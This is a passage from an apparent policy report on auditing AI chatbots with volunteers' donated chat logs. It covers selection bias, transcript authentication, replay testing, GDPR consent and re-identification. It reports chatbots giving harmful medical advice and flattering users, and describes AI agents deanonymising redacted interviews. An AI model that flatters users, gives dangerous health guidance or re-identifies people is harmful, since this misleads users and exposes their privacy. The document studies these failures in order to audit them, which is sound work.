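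*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had the clearest effect on policy. The researchers worked with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado whose transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the defeat on the companies' lobbyists, who could cite internal data, while platforms often dismissed drivers' stories as unrepresentative. The union was interested in misleading bonus offers, but documenting them would have required drivers to photograph their screens within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The researchers and the union instead decided to measure the take rate, which is the share of each fare that the platform keeps.

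The tool collected more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers told the researchers that it had influenced the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which requires more disclosure from the platforms, though nobody can know whether the bill would have passed without the data. The sample was also narrower than the number of trips suggests, since each driver supplied about 1,700 on average. But the union had a specific bill to support and chose a figure that legislators could easily understand. An intermediary would do well to decide who could act on its findings before it chooses what to measure.

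### Failures that nobody reports

People can complain only about faults they notice. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to examine 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the WildChat dataset. The model judged that 62,557 of them, or 63%, contained a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign in the chat that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

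Some of these users ended the conversation without explanation. Others accepted a confident but wrong answer, or received a plausible answer to a question they had not asked. A member who stops taking a medicine because the chatbot sounded certain may have accepted a wrong answer, and would have no reason to contact the intermediary.

The 79% figure overstates how often people overlook a fault. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object in a later one. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. A user can also say nothing to the chatbot but complain to somebody else. AI models did all the labelling, and although two of them agreed on 94% of the judgements about failures, they could share mistakes.

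Newer models fail less often. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four models available in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from about 42% for the original replies to below 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. As failures become rarer, an intermediary may receive too few complaints to detect a pattern.

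Here an intermediary that holds logs has an advantage over one that only takes complaints. It could ask a clinician to check a random sample of members' conversations about medication, including those of members who hadn't complained. If the clinician found dangerous advice in 20 conversations, and members had complained about four of them, the intermediary could estimate that about one case in five leads to a complaint. With a larger sample, it could make the same estimate for each age group and replace a guess about b with evidence.

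### Duplicate, mistaken and coordinated complaints

One incident can produce several complaints. A teenager and both parents might report the same conversation, or a member might complain again after getting no reply. Staff can detect these duplicates by comparing message identifiers in the logs, and should count the incident once. Staff should count complaints from different people about different conversations separately, even when the system gave identical advice, because the repetition is evidence of how the system behaves across users.

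Members can also misremember what the chatbot wrote, or object to advice that was correct. Staff can check the wording in a log, but they may need a clinician to judge whether the advice was dangerous. If there are thousands of complaints, staff could check a random sample from each group. If 60 of 100 sampled complaints from one group are valid, the analyst can estimate that about 60% of all that group's complaints are valid.

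The proportion of reports that reviewers confirm as problems depends heavily on what the intermediary asks people to report. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, and its reviewers judged that only 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. A broad question can reveal unexpected problems, but an auditor needs a narrower definition to measure how common any one of them is.

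Staff should not reject a complaint merely because it is unusual. A practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues explained that in ordinary data labelling, a company might discard the answers of someone who always disagrees with everyone else. In an audit, that person may be the only one who recognises an insult or knows about a rare illness. An intermediary should therefore investigate a single serious complaint if the log supports it, even without a statistical pattern.

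Coordinated complaints are harder to deal with. Online crowds sometimes flood a product with hostile reviews, and a rival company or a political campaign could do the same to a chatbot. This would undermine the basic report-share test, which treats reports as independent. Typical signs of coordination are a burst of new members, identical wording and complaints all arriving on the same day.

However, a news story about a real fault could produce the same signs. Staff can ask people how they heard about the problem, repeat the analysis without the burst, and give more weight to conversations from before the publicity. A member could alter the dates in an exported file, so for important cases the auditor should ask the provider to confirm the message identifiers and times.

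Some people provoke a fault on purpose to see whether they can, and Dai and colleagues found examples among the posts about ChatGPT's flattery. These complaints can show an auditor that a fault exists and how to reproduce it, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. The complaint form should therefore ask whether the member was testing the chatbot, and analysts should exclude deliberate tests from any rate they calculate.

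Payment could encourage more people to report, but it could also encourage them to invent or provoke faults. One team in Deng and colleagues' study considered paying users for good feedback and dropped the idea because it could not define "good". An intermediary could avoid that difficulty by paying a small, fixed amount to randomly chosen members for answering a survey, whether or not they have a complaint.

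## What volunteers' logs cannot show an auditor

Members' logs can prove that a failure happens, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens or what causes it. One genuine transcript from the 40 members who complained about medication is enough to prove that the chatbot can encourage someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. An auditor can't say how many users receive such advice without knowing how members differ from other users, and explaining why the chatbot gave it usually requires records that members do not have.

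### Proving that a failure happens

A single counterexample refutes a provider's claim that its chatbot never does something, however unusual the person who supplied it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that their volunteers do not represent the populations of the four countries, but the failures in the volunteers' chats still happened. One of the two researchers read 400 of the health conversations, including 128 that the AI judge had rated high-risk, and found a specific fault in each of the 128. In 56 cases ChatGPT had failed to refer the user to a professional or had played down the urgency, and in 61 it had given wrong or harmful guidance. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease. A clinician might disagree with some of these judgements, but could check them against the text.

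Logs are much better evidence that a failure happens than that it never happens. If none of 20,000 randomly chosen users encountered a failure, an auditor could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than about one user in 6,700. For a chatbot with 700 million users, that could still be up to about 105,000 people. Volunteers' logs do not support even this conclusion, because the people who encountered the failure may not have volunteered.

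### Checking that a transcript is genuine

A ChatGPT export stores conversations as ordinary text, so a member could rewrite a reply and leave no obvious trace. Screenshots are just as easy to fake. The provider could also accuse the intermediary of tampering. To guard against that, the intermediary's staff can compute a hash of the file on the day it arrives and give the hash to a third party. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash does not show whether the member edited the file before sending it.

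Shared links offer better proof of origin. ChatGPT and several other chatbots already let users publish a conversation on the provider's own website, and *ShareChat* (2025) is a dataset built from such pages. The provider hosts the page, so the member cannot edit the replies. However, anyone with the link can read the conversation, so shared links suit medical chats poorly. The page can also disappear, so an auditor should save it promptly in front of a witness.

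An export signed by the provider would be more private. Only the provider could produce the digital signature, and anyone could use a published key to check that the file was unchanged. No major chatbot provider appears to offer this. Karnam and colleagues do not list a signature among the contents of a ChatGPT export, so an auditor still has to ask the provider to confirm important messages.

An attested connection does not need the provider's help. Normally, a recording of an encrypted web session proves nothing to outsiders, because the user's computer holds the keys and could have forged it. With a protocol such as the open-source TLSNotary, a third party holds part of the key during the session and can later confirm which website the data came from without reading the data. The software works, but no chatbot audit seems to have used it. For now, the intermediary could ask the provider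 to send it files directly, or have staff watch by video while a member downloads an export.

A genuine transcript can still mislead if it omits the member's account settings. A member might have used those settings to tell the chatbot to play a reckless doctor, so the intermediary should ask for them along with any serious complaint.

### Estimating how often it happens

Suppose staff search the logs of all 20,000 members and find that 400 members, or 2%, received dangerous medical advice. If the members were a random sample of users, the sampling error would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 1.8% and 2.2%.

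But people may join because the chatbot harmed them. If harmed users are ten times as likely to join as other users, each harmed member stands for only a tenth as many people as an unharmed member does. The 400 harmed members should then count as 40, against 19,600 unharmed ones, and the true rate is 40 out of 19,640, or about 0.2%. In general, if *s* is the rate among members and harmed users are *k* times as likely to join:

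*true rate = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))*

The table applies this formula to the same 400 members, for a chatbot with 700 million users.

| How likely harmed users are to join, compared with others (*k*) | True rate | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 3.9% | 27 million |
| Equally likely | 2.0% | 14 million |
| Twice as likely | 1.0% | 7 million |
| 10 times | 0.2% | 1.4 million |
| 50 times | 0.04% | 290,000 |

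Harmed users could be less likely to join if they are ashamed of what they wrote, too ill to take part or unaware that the advice was wrong. The intermediary cannot work out *k* from its logs, because they contain nothing about people who did not join.

Recruiting more members in the same way would not correct the estimate. With 200,000 members, the sampling error would fall to about 0.06 percentage points, but the rate among members would still be 2%. If the true rate were 0.2%, the intermediary would become more confident in an estimate that was ten times too high. A random sample of 2,000 users would have a larger sampling error, about 0.2 percentage points, but its estimates would center on the true rate.

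Vaccine surveys show how large this error can be, because researchers can check them against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points. In India, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than a designed survey with 2,700, although both gave estimates that were too high.

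Both studies use a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

*error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ*

Here *N* is the number of users, *n* is the number of members, σ measures how much users differ in whether they were harmed, and ρ is the correlation between being harmed and being a member. In the example where *k* is 10, the square root is about 187 and σ is about 0.045. A correlation of 0.002 is then enough to make a true rate of 0.2% appear to be 2%. If the intermediary recruits ten times as many people in the same way, the square root shrinks but ρ grows by the same factor, so the error stays the same.

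*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American study, agrees that big surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by this correlation alone. The correlation covers only sampling bias and does not determine whether a survey can track trends. An intermediary could likewise misjudge the level of harm but correctly report that it has risen. If dangerous advice became twice as common among the same members after an update, their reasons for joining would not explain the change. Analysts should exclude people who joined after the update, since news of the fault may have attracted them.

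An auditor must also decide whether to count people or conversations. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the AI judge rated about one in five health conversations high-risk when it saw each reply without the user's history. In every country, however, more than half of the users with health conversations had at least one that was high-risk. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one could mislead readers.

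### Who donates their chats

Few studies of donated chats can compare donors with people who refused. An exception is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and offered $20 to those who also donated chats. Only 237 (21%) did. Donors had to install a browser extension, and they chose which chats to share.

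Everyone had answered the survey, so the researchers could test which answers predicted donation. People who had used Character.AI for longer, were single or disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. A pool recruited this way would probably make the chatbot's users look less happy than they are.

The paper is inconsistent about heavy users. The text describes donors as more intensive users, but the table it refers to gives intensity a coefficient of −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38). This means that heavier users were less likely to donate, with other factors held constant. The table's caption matches the coefficient, so the text is probably wrong. If so, the donor pool would contain too many unhappy users and too few heavy ones, and these two errors could bias an estimate of harm in opposite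 directions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and uses the result to adjust the findings from those who did. Their donation equation includes only length of use, gender, age and relationship status, and omits well-being, intensity and self-disclosure, the last two of which are among the strongest predictors in the other table. A Heckman model can in principle adjust for unmeasured factors, but to do so reliably it needs a variable that affects donation but not the outcome, such as a randomly varied payment. Every factor in their donation equation also appears in the main model of well-being, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

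A second comparison is more reassuring, but only about people who had already donated once. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), researchers went back to 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and asked for records of the paid studies they had completed on Prolific. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, almost the same as the median of 0.259 for the 342 who did not. The comparison leaves out the other 2,117 of the 2,884 eligible people, who never donated a history.

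Sehgal and colleagues also found that a few people can determine a rate when they studied how often people use ChatGPT to answer paid studies. Of the 408 people with usable records, 68% had done so at least once, but as a group they had used it in only 1% of the studies they submitted. 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases, and without them the rate fell to 0.4%. If a chatbot's fault mostly affected a few heavy users, the rate in a small pool would depend on whether those users had joined.

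Some people who are willing to donate their data never manage to. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for their data. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded. Completion rates also vary between services. In the study of four social media platforms described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), TikTok users were the least likely to complete a donation. An intermediary therefore cannot assume that *k* measured for one chatbot applies to another.

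### What weighting and random recruitment can repair

Weighting corrects for differences that the intermediary can measure. If people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 20% of members, an analyst can count each of them as half a person and everyone else as 1.125. This requires reliable figures for all users.

Weighting by age does not help if harmed 70-year-olds are more likely to join than unharmed 70-year-olds, because it treats the members in each age group as typical of that group. Weighting by more characteristics, such as health and hours of use, makes this assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

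Random recruitment deals with the problem earlier, because being harmed no longer affects who is invited. The intermediary could write to randomly chosen households, ask who uses the chatbot, and pay those people to donate their logs. The chatbot's provider could do this more cheaply by inviting a random sample of accounts on the intermediary's behalf.

People can still refuse to share their logs, and those whom the chatbot harmed may refuse more or less often than others. The intermediary should publish the refusal rate and put one short question to everyone who refuses, such as whether the chatbot has ever given them advice they considered dangerous. If their answers are similar to donors' answers, the estimate becomes more credible. A random panel of 2,000 people, kept separate from the 20,000 volunteers, might be the best use of a limited budget. The volunteers would supply examples of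 faults, and the panel would help estimate how common those faults are.

### Finding the cause

Several hidden causes could explain the 40 complaints. The provider might have changed the system prompt to make replies shorter, which might have led the model to omit warnings. Some members might have told the chatbot in their settings to be blunt, or its memory might have stored that they dislike taking pills. The complaints might also come from a new model version or from a trial feature that only some accounts received. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the transcripts could look the same.

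Even a clear pattern in the logs can have several explanations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the model names in exports to compare successive versions of ChatGPT. The share of health conversations rated high-risk rose in all four countries from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The pattern remained after they adjusted for country and question type, and it also appeared among people who had used consecutive models.

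They still could not determine why. Newer models might refuse fewer questions or be trained to be so helpful that they are slower to refer people elsewhere. These models might also keep users talking longer, which could raise the risk rating even if individual replies were no worse, because each conversation received the score of its worst reply and longer conversations contain more replies. Users may also have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it.

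Studies of companion chatbots have the same difficulty. Chu and colleagues conclude that their estimates support claims about how the systems respond, "not why". Zhang and colleagues had Character.AI chats spanning more than two years but could not find out whether the company had changed its moderation rules in that time.

Trials that providers run on their users could supply the missing evidence. If a provider randomly gives a new memory feature to half its accounts, the two halves should otherwise be alike. An auditor who knew which accounts had the feature could compare how often each half received dangerous advice, and a large difference would be strong evidence that the feature caused it. Members could find out which half they are in through an access request.

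An intermediary could also run small trials. For example, it could ask 1,000 willing members to let a random draw decide whether they switch memory off for a month, and then compare the two groups' logs. Such trials could test only settings that users control, and the intermediary could not ethically assign anyone to a setting it had reason to believe was dangerous.

The model's hidden reasoning is harder to replace. It might mention a warning that the model left out of the reply, or show that the model misread the name of the medicine. Without it, an auditor can find out which inputs change the reply but has to guess how the model produced it.

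### Replaying a conversation

The simplest way to test a cause is to send the member's messages to the chatbot again. The auditor should use a new account, with memory off and default settings, and repeat the test many times because the chatbot can answer the same prompt differently. For a long conversation, the auditor should keep the original replies and regenerate only the last one, because the member's later messages may not fit new replies. Keeping the original replies usually requires the developer interface, where the model may run without the consumer app's system prompt.

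Replay works best when the auditor changes one thing at a time. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30 of 200 replays, but in 2 of 200 after the auditor deletes an early message in which the member complained about side effects. That message evidently affects the current system's advice. The auditor could then add the member's settings and stored memories to see whether the rate rises.

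A failed replay proves much less than a successful one. The provider may have retired the model or changed its instructions, or a web page the chatbot consulted may have changed. The fault may also be rare. If it occurs once in 1,000 attempts, 100 replays will miss it about 90% of the time. A fault this rare could still affect many people if millions ask the question.

A replay that reproduces the bad advice can also mislead the auditor, because the current system may give the same advice for a different reason. Replay therefore gives the best evidence when the original version is still available and the auditor starts soon after the complaint. For older complaints, the auditor needs the provider to restore the model with its original configuration or release the records of the exchange.

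### How audit results change with the data supplied

An auditor who receives data from a provider can also reach wrong conclusions if the data is incomplete. Zaccour and colleagues measured this by simulating audits for which they knew the right answer. They built one model to predict whether people on parole would reoffend, using records of 25,835 people in the US state of Georgia. A second model predicted whether people had public health insurance, using 221,702 records from New York. The simulated auditor had to check whether each model treated Black and white people differently (the insurance data grouped Black people with Native Americans).

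The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and gave the auditor the rest. They ran the audit with complete data to establish a reference range, then degraded the data and counted how many new estimates still fell within that range. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the records.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the reference range |
|---|---|
| Group totals with moderate random noise added, from the full audit data | 100% |
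| Individual records, but only 30% of them | 68% |
| Individual records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| The same incomplete records, without the model's predictions | 25% |
| Synthetic records, generated to resemble the real ones | 8% at most |

Some of these errors would reverse the conclusion. In one test the model put Black people at a slight disadvantage, but in more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people it appeared to disadvantage white people. The same happened in a quarter of the samples of 500. Synthetic data consistently hid disparities, and one method of generating it made every model look fair.

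These results apply only loosely to chatbots. The models made yes-or-no predictions and the auditor knew the correct answers, whereas a clinician may have to decide whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous. Zaccour and colleagues note that auditors with donated data may lack the model's outputs and have to build a copy of the model. Chat logs avoid this problem because they contain the outputs. But the simulated samples were random, while an intermediary's would also have selection bias.

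An auditor can still use the simulations to help decide what to request. If a provider will not release individual logs, noisy totals for large groups could be accurate enough for a first comparison. The auditor should not accept synthetic transcripts in place of real ones. The intermediary should also check whether its redaction software deletes more from some groups' chats than from others', for instance because it handles one language badly.

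### When a rough estimate is enough

Volunteers' logs cannot measure how common a fault is, as providers will point out, but an auditor can have good reason to investigate before anyone knows the rate. Even if harmed users were 50 times as likely to join as others, the 400 cases would imply about 290,000 affected people among 700 million users. An estimate of that size is enough to justify a closer look when the possible harm is serious.

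The next step need not be expensive. The auditor could use the members' transcripts to define the fault, and the provider could search a random sample of all its conversations for it. If the provider found that the advice was extremely rare, it could publish the figure and let the auditor check how it ran the search. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare this kind of monitoring to pharmacovigilance, the compulsory tracking of side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and offer donated chats as a prototype for AI.

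Auditors have limited time, however, and almost any large pool of logs will contain something alarming. The intermediary should prioritize faults that could cause serious injury, that several unconnected members have reported, and that an auditor can reproduce. It should not present the rate among its members as the rate among all users. In the example, it could report that it had found dangerous advice in the logs of 400 members, that the rate among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 4%, and that it had asked the provider for a count.

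## Consent, other people's data and re-identification

Staff who search 20,000 people's chats for dangerous medical advice will also read about members' illnesses, marriages and jobs, and about relatives and colleagues who never joined. Members can consent for themselves, within limits, but usually not for the other people in their chats. Recent experiments suggest that removing names protects neither group well.

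### What a member can agree to

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, informed and specific to a purpose, and a member can withdraw it at any time. An organisation may not use data about health, religion, sexuality, political opinions or a few other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. An intermediary would most likely rely on the exception for explicit consent, which requires the member to state their agreement expressly, for example by signing a sentence that mentions health data. Almost any long chat history touches on one of these subjects, so the intermediary should ask every member for explicit consent.

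"Future audits" is probably too vague to count as a specific purpose. The law makes some allowance for scientists, who often collect data before they know their exact questions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained this allowance in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026). Under the draft, researchers can ask for "broad consent" to an area of research, such as oncology, but cannot merely mention scientific research. By analogy, a member could agree to independent, published studies of the safety of chatbots' health advice. The public consultation closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the final wording may differ.

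The allowance covers an audit only if the audit is genuine research. The EDPB lists six factors for judging this, including a systematic method, ethical standards, freedom to publish and the aim of adding to public knowledge. An audit by qualified researchers who publish their methods and results would probably satisfy them. An audit that the provider can keep secret might not, and the intermediary would then normally need members' consent to that particular audit.

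A specific purpose also protects members from later uses they did not expect. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives the example of PATTERN, a tool the US government built to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the government told the prison service to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Insurers could likewise seek to use an archive of health chats.

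Broad consent requires extra safeguards. The EDPB describes a network of university hospitals that shares patients' records with researchers. An independent ethics committee approves each project, a website lists the projects, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about them. The hospitals add new records for five years and then ask each patient to consent again. A data trust or cooperative could adopt nearly all of these safeguards.

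Some people with important evidence may be unable to consent. The EDPB advises researchers not to rely on consent from patients whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. Someone experiencing a delusion that a chatbot has reinforced could be in that position. The intermediary could ask a clinician for advice, or wait until the person has recovered.

### Can a trustee consent for a member?

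The GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes, so a trustee cannot give consent for an adult who has made no choice. But a trustee can decide which requests fit a choice the member has already made. If a member has agreed to the use of their data in published studies of chatbots' health advice, the trustee can approve a study on drug interactions and reject another health study without asking the member again. A study of chatbots' political bias would need new consent.

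The EDPB names an independent data trustee as a possible safeguard for broad consent, which suggests that regulators would accept this arrangement. However, it describes the trustee as a neutral intermediary between the holder and the user of data, whereas a trustee with a duty of loyalty must act in the members' interests. This difference should not matter much, because the safeguard exists to protect the people whose data is used.

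In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), a working group suggests a way for trustees to benefit from data rights that people cannot legally transfer. A member would keep the right but declare that they hold it on trust for the trustee, who would have to use the benefit according to the trust's terms. This might work for access requests, but it suits consent badly because members must remain free to withdraw their consent, regardless of what the trust deed says.

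### A member who withdraws

Suppose a member, Maria, asks a chatbot whether her father, who has dementia, can stop taking a medicine. In another chat, she asks how to deal with a colleague who comes to work drunk. She donates both conversations. An auditor copies them and publishes a finding, and Maria then withdraws her consent.

Her consent covered her father's data only if she was his legal guardian. Information about his dementia is sensitive health data, so the intermediary needed a separate legal ground from the day it received the chat. That could be his explicit consent, if he can still give it, or a national law that permits health research with safeguards. Information about the colleague's drinking may raise the same problem.

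Both men would normally have a right to know that the intermediary holds their data. The GDPR makes exceptions, for instance when telling people would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The EDPB gives the example of researchers who interview victims of domestic violence under a statutory duty of secrecy and so do not inform the alleged abusers. An intermediary is unlikely to have such a duty unless legislators create one.

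It would be better to remove most of this information before the auditor sees it. To judge the advice about the medicine, the auditor needs the father's approximate age, illness and other medicines, but not his name or town. The chat about the colleague is irrelevant to the audit, so the auditor should never have received it.

When Maria withdraws, the intermediary must stop using her chats and delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. In practice, deleting them removes her father's data too. He could also have asked for its deletion, even if Maria had wanted the chat to stay in the archive.

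The intermediary must tell the auditor about the deletion where feasible. If the auditor was relying on Maria's consent, it must delete its copy too. The GDPR makes an exception for research that deletion would seriously impair, which the EDPB considers more likely to apply to a small study where each person matters. Losing one member out of 20,000 would hardly qualify, but losing one of the 40 complainants might. Even then, the auditor would need a legal ground other than Maria's consent to keep the chat.

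The published finding can stay, because withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful and a statement that 31 of 40 conversations contained dangerous advice identifies nobody. The EDPB wants researchers to warn people beforehand that they cannot retrieve their data from anonymised results. However, the colleague or a neighbour might recognise the family from a long quotation, so the auditor should paraphrase such passages or ask Maria for separate permission to quote them.

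Withdrawal can weaken an audit later, because the auditor may no longer have the transcript if the provider disputes the finding after a year. A second expert should therefore check every important conversation early and record a judgement.

### Why removing names is not enough

A few ordinary details can identify a person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, cite an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify about 87% of Americans. Chat histories contain many more details. Zaman and Hoque quote a ChatGPT memory about a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. They altered the details for publication, but a neighbour who read the original might have recognised the person.

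Zaman and Hoque had a language model rate the privacy risk of 179,057 conversations from the four-country collection. The model labelled 21% as containing health information and gave 3.6% one of the two highest risk scores on a five-point scale. At that rate, the imagined archive of 3.2 million conversations would contain about 116,000 high-risk ones. Two people checked 200 of the model's labels and agreed with 94% of them. This check measured only the accuracy of the labels, and nobody tried to identify the users.

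The 21% also includes many fairly harmless conversations. In about 40% of them, the main disclosure was a detail such as age or occupation, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise or sleep. More worryingly, the model labeled the name of a hospital, clinic or doctor as the main risk in about 9% of the health conversations. Either the redaction software missed many of these names, or the model counted the placeholders that replaced them.

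Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well Llama 3.3 could guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 of the same donors from their messages. They first removed messages in which people stated characteristics such as their age, gender or religion. They report weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both wrong guesses and missed members of a group. The percentages below are calculated from their results for each group.

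| What the model guessed | Weighted F1 | Users guessed correctly | Correct if it always gave the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket (of four) | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

For at least half of the users whose country or gender the model guessed correctly, its guess was stable after the first 5% of their messages. Some of these guesses were easy, because the model could identify most Brazilians by their Portuguese. The model also relied on stereotypes, and mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, so an analyst should not use such guesses to fill in members' missing ages.

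Even when data includes country, gender and age but no name, AI agents that search the web can sometimes find the name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications, in some cases identifying the interviewee. Wen and Li report that *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) identified nine of 33 scientists. When Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking.

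Anthropic did not publish the interviewees' identities, so nobody could be sure how many matches the models had missed. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Two of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a commercial provider's safeguards would not stop an attacker. Confidence was also a good sign of accuracy, since 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers from six set-ups were correct. Masking names, places and organisations helped little. At least one model still identified the right person in 85% of a sample of transcripts that models had identified before masking.

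The 48% is probably far too high for ordinary members, because Wen and Li chose people with public web pages. The 3.4% may be a better starting point, and would mean 680 of 20,000 members. It could be too high, because professionals describe distinctive work that a search engine can find, or too low, because a complete chat history reveals much more than one interview. None of these studies tried to name people from complete chat histories.

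An intermediary should treat redacted chats as personal data. The EDPB warns researchers not to suggest to people that their data will be anonymous when someone could still identify them indirectly.

### What each safeguard costs the auditor

Redaction on the member's own device keeps the removed details out of the archive. Software can delete a name or change "73" to "in his seventies". But it can also delete evidence, such as a dose, and the chatbot may answer a redacted prompt differently when an auditor replays it. Replacing details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy of the models Wen and Li tested. An auditor who received a transcript altered this way could not trust the facts in it.

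In a secure facility, the auditor works on the intermediary's servers and takes away only results that staff have checked. The EDPB describes a public agency that gives researchers remote access to pupils' records, including teachers' notes on their well-being, but lets them download only aggregate figures. Because the auditor can read conversations in full, this approach reduces the audit's accuracy less than redaction does, but it is slower and less convenient. The auditor needs approval before starting, cannot send the text to an outside AI model for labelling, and has to ask permission to replay a conversation on the live chatbot. If staff always refuse, the auditor cannot reproduce faults found in the conversations.

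Adding random noise to published statistics protects the people they describe. Under differential privacy, the usual method, the noise is large enough that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. For a count to which each member adds at most one, the standard method produces an average error of 1/ε. If ε is 1, a count of 40 complaints will be off by about one. If ε is 0.1, it will be off by about ten. An error of ten might be acceptable for the 40 complaints, but it would be larger than the count of seven from people over 65.

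Each additional statistic weakens the protection. If the intermediary splits a total ε of 1 equally among 20 counts, each will have an average error of 20. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that anonymisation methods can introduce biases that mislead analysts, although large totals remained usable under moderate noise in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations. Noise does not protect transcripts. An auditor inside a secure facility could use exact counts and add noise only to the published ones.

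Asking for consent to each study gives members the most control but shrinks the auditor's sample. If 30% of the 20,000 members consent, the auditor has 6,000 histories and another source of selection bias. Waiting for replies also takes weeks, during which the provider may change the model. The intermediary could reduce these problems by asking for separate consent only for full transcripts and relying on broad consent for counts.

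### Payment and pressure to contribute

Consent is not freely given if refusing has bad consequences. An employer that runs an intermediary for its staff, or a clinic that asks patients to join one before treatment, would pressure people to join. The EDPB advises researchers to avoid relying on consent when they doubt that a vulnerable person can refuse, and its examples include prisoners, pupils and unemployed people.

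Payment can also put pressure on people to consent. In the EDPB's view, consent is normally still freely given when people are compensated for lost earnings, but it may not be when the payment makes up a significant part of their regular income. Karnam and colleagues' participants could earn at most $12, which would rarely change an American's finances, but a monthly payment might change the finances of people who live on online piecework.

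Andrus and Villeneuve see promise in data trusts and cooperatives but fear that payment could lead exploited and disadvantaged people to offer more of their data than others do, leaving wealthier people with more privacy. They give no figures from a working intermediary. People paid the same fee can also give up different amounts of privacy. In Zaman and Hoque's data, 5.5% of Brazilians' conversations were high-risk, compared with 3.2% of Indians', and women's conversations were high-risk more often than men's.

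An intermediary that doesn't pay contributors may attract mainly people with spare time and an interest in data. A modest flat fee for their time seems a reasonable compromise. The intermediary should not pay more for intimate chats, and should let people keep the money if they withdraw.

### Hackers and court orders

The intermediary's archive creates a second copy of members' chats that hackers could steal, along with members' accounts of what happened afterwards. The intermediary can reduce the risk by leaving full histories with members until an audit needs them, storing names separately from chats, and deleting files when an audit ends. Each measure makes it harder to go back to old conversations when a new fault appears.

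Courts are harder to guard against, because a trustee's duty of loyalty does not override a valid order. Zaman and Garimella list court-ordered retention as one way chat logs spread beyond their original use. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. If a member is suing a provider or is in a custody dispute with a former spouse, the other side might demand the member's file from the intermediary. The trustees could contest an overly broad demand and, where the law allows, warn the member.

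In the United States, some researchers have stronger protection through a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally bars them from disclosing identifiable, sensitive research data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. An intermediary could seek one for a health study, but the certificate might not cover an archive that exists mainly to handle complaints.

### What experience and a trustee can add

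Hospitals and social scientists already handle data as sensitive as this when they study illness, child abuse and domestic violence. They use ethics committees, confidentiality rules and secure facilities, and few people would want them to stop just because some risk remains. The EDPB's examples show that regulators consider such arrangements acceptable, but they don't show how often the arrangements fail. Chat histories are somewhat harder to manage than most research records because they can cover any part of life and mention other people unpredictably.

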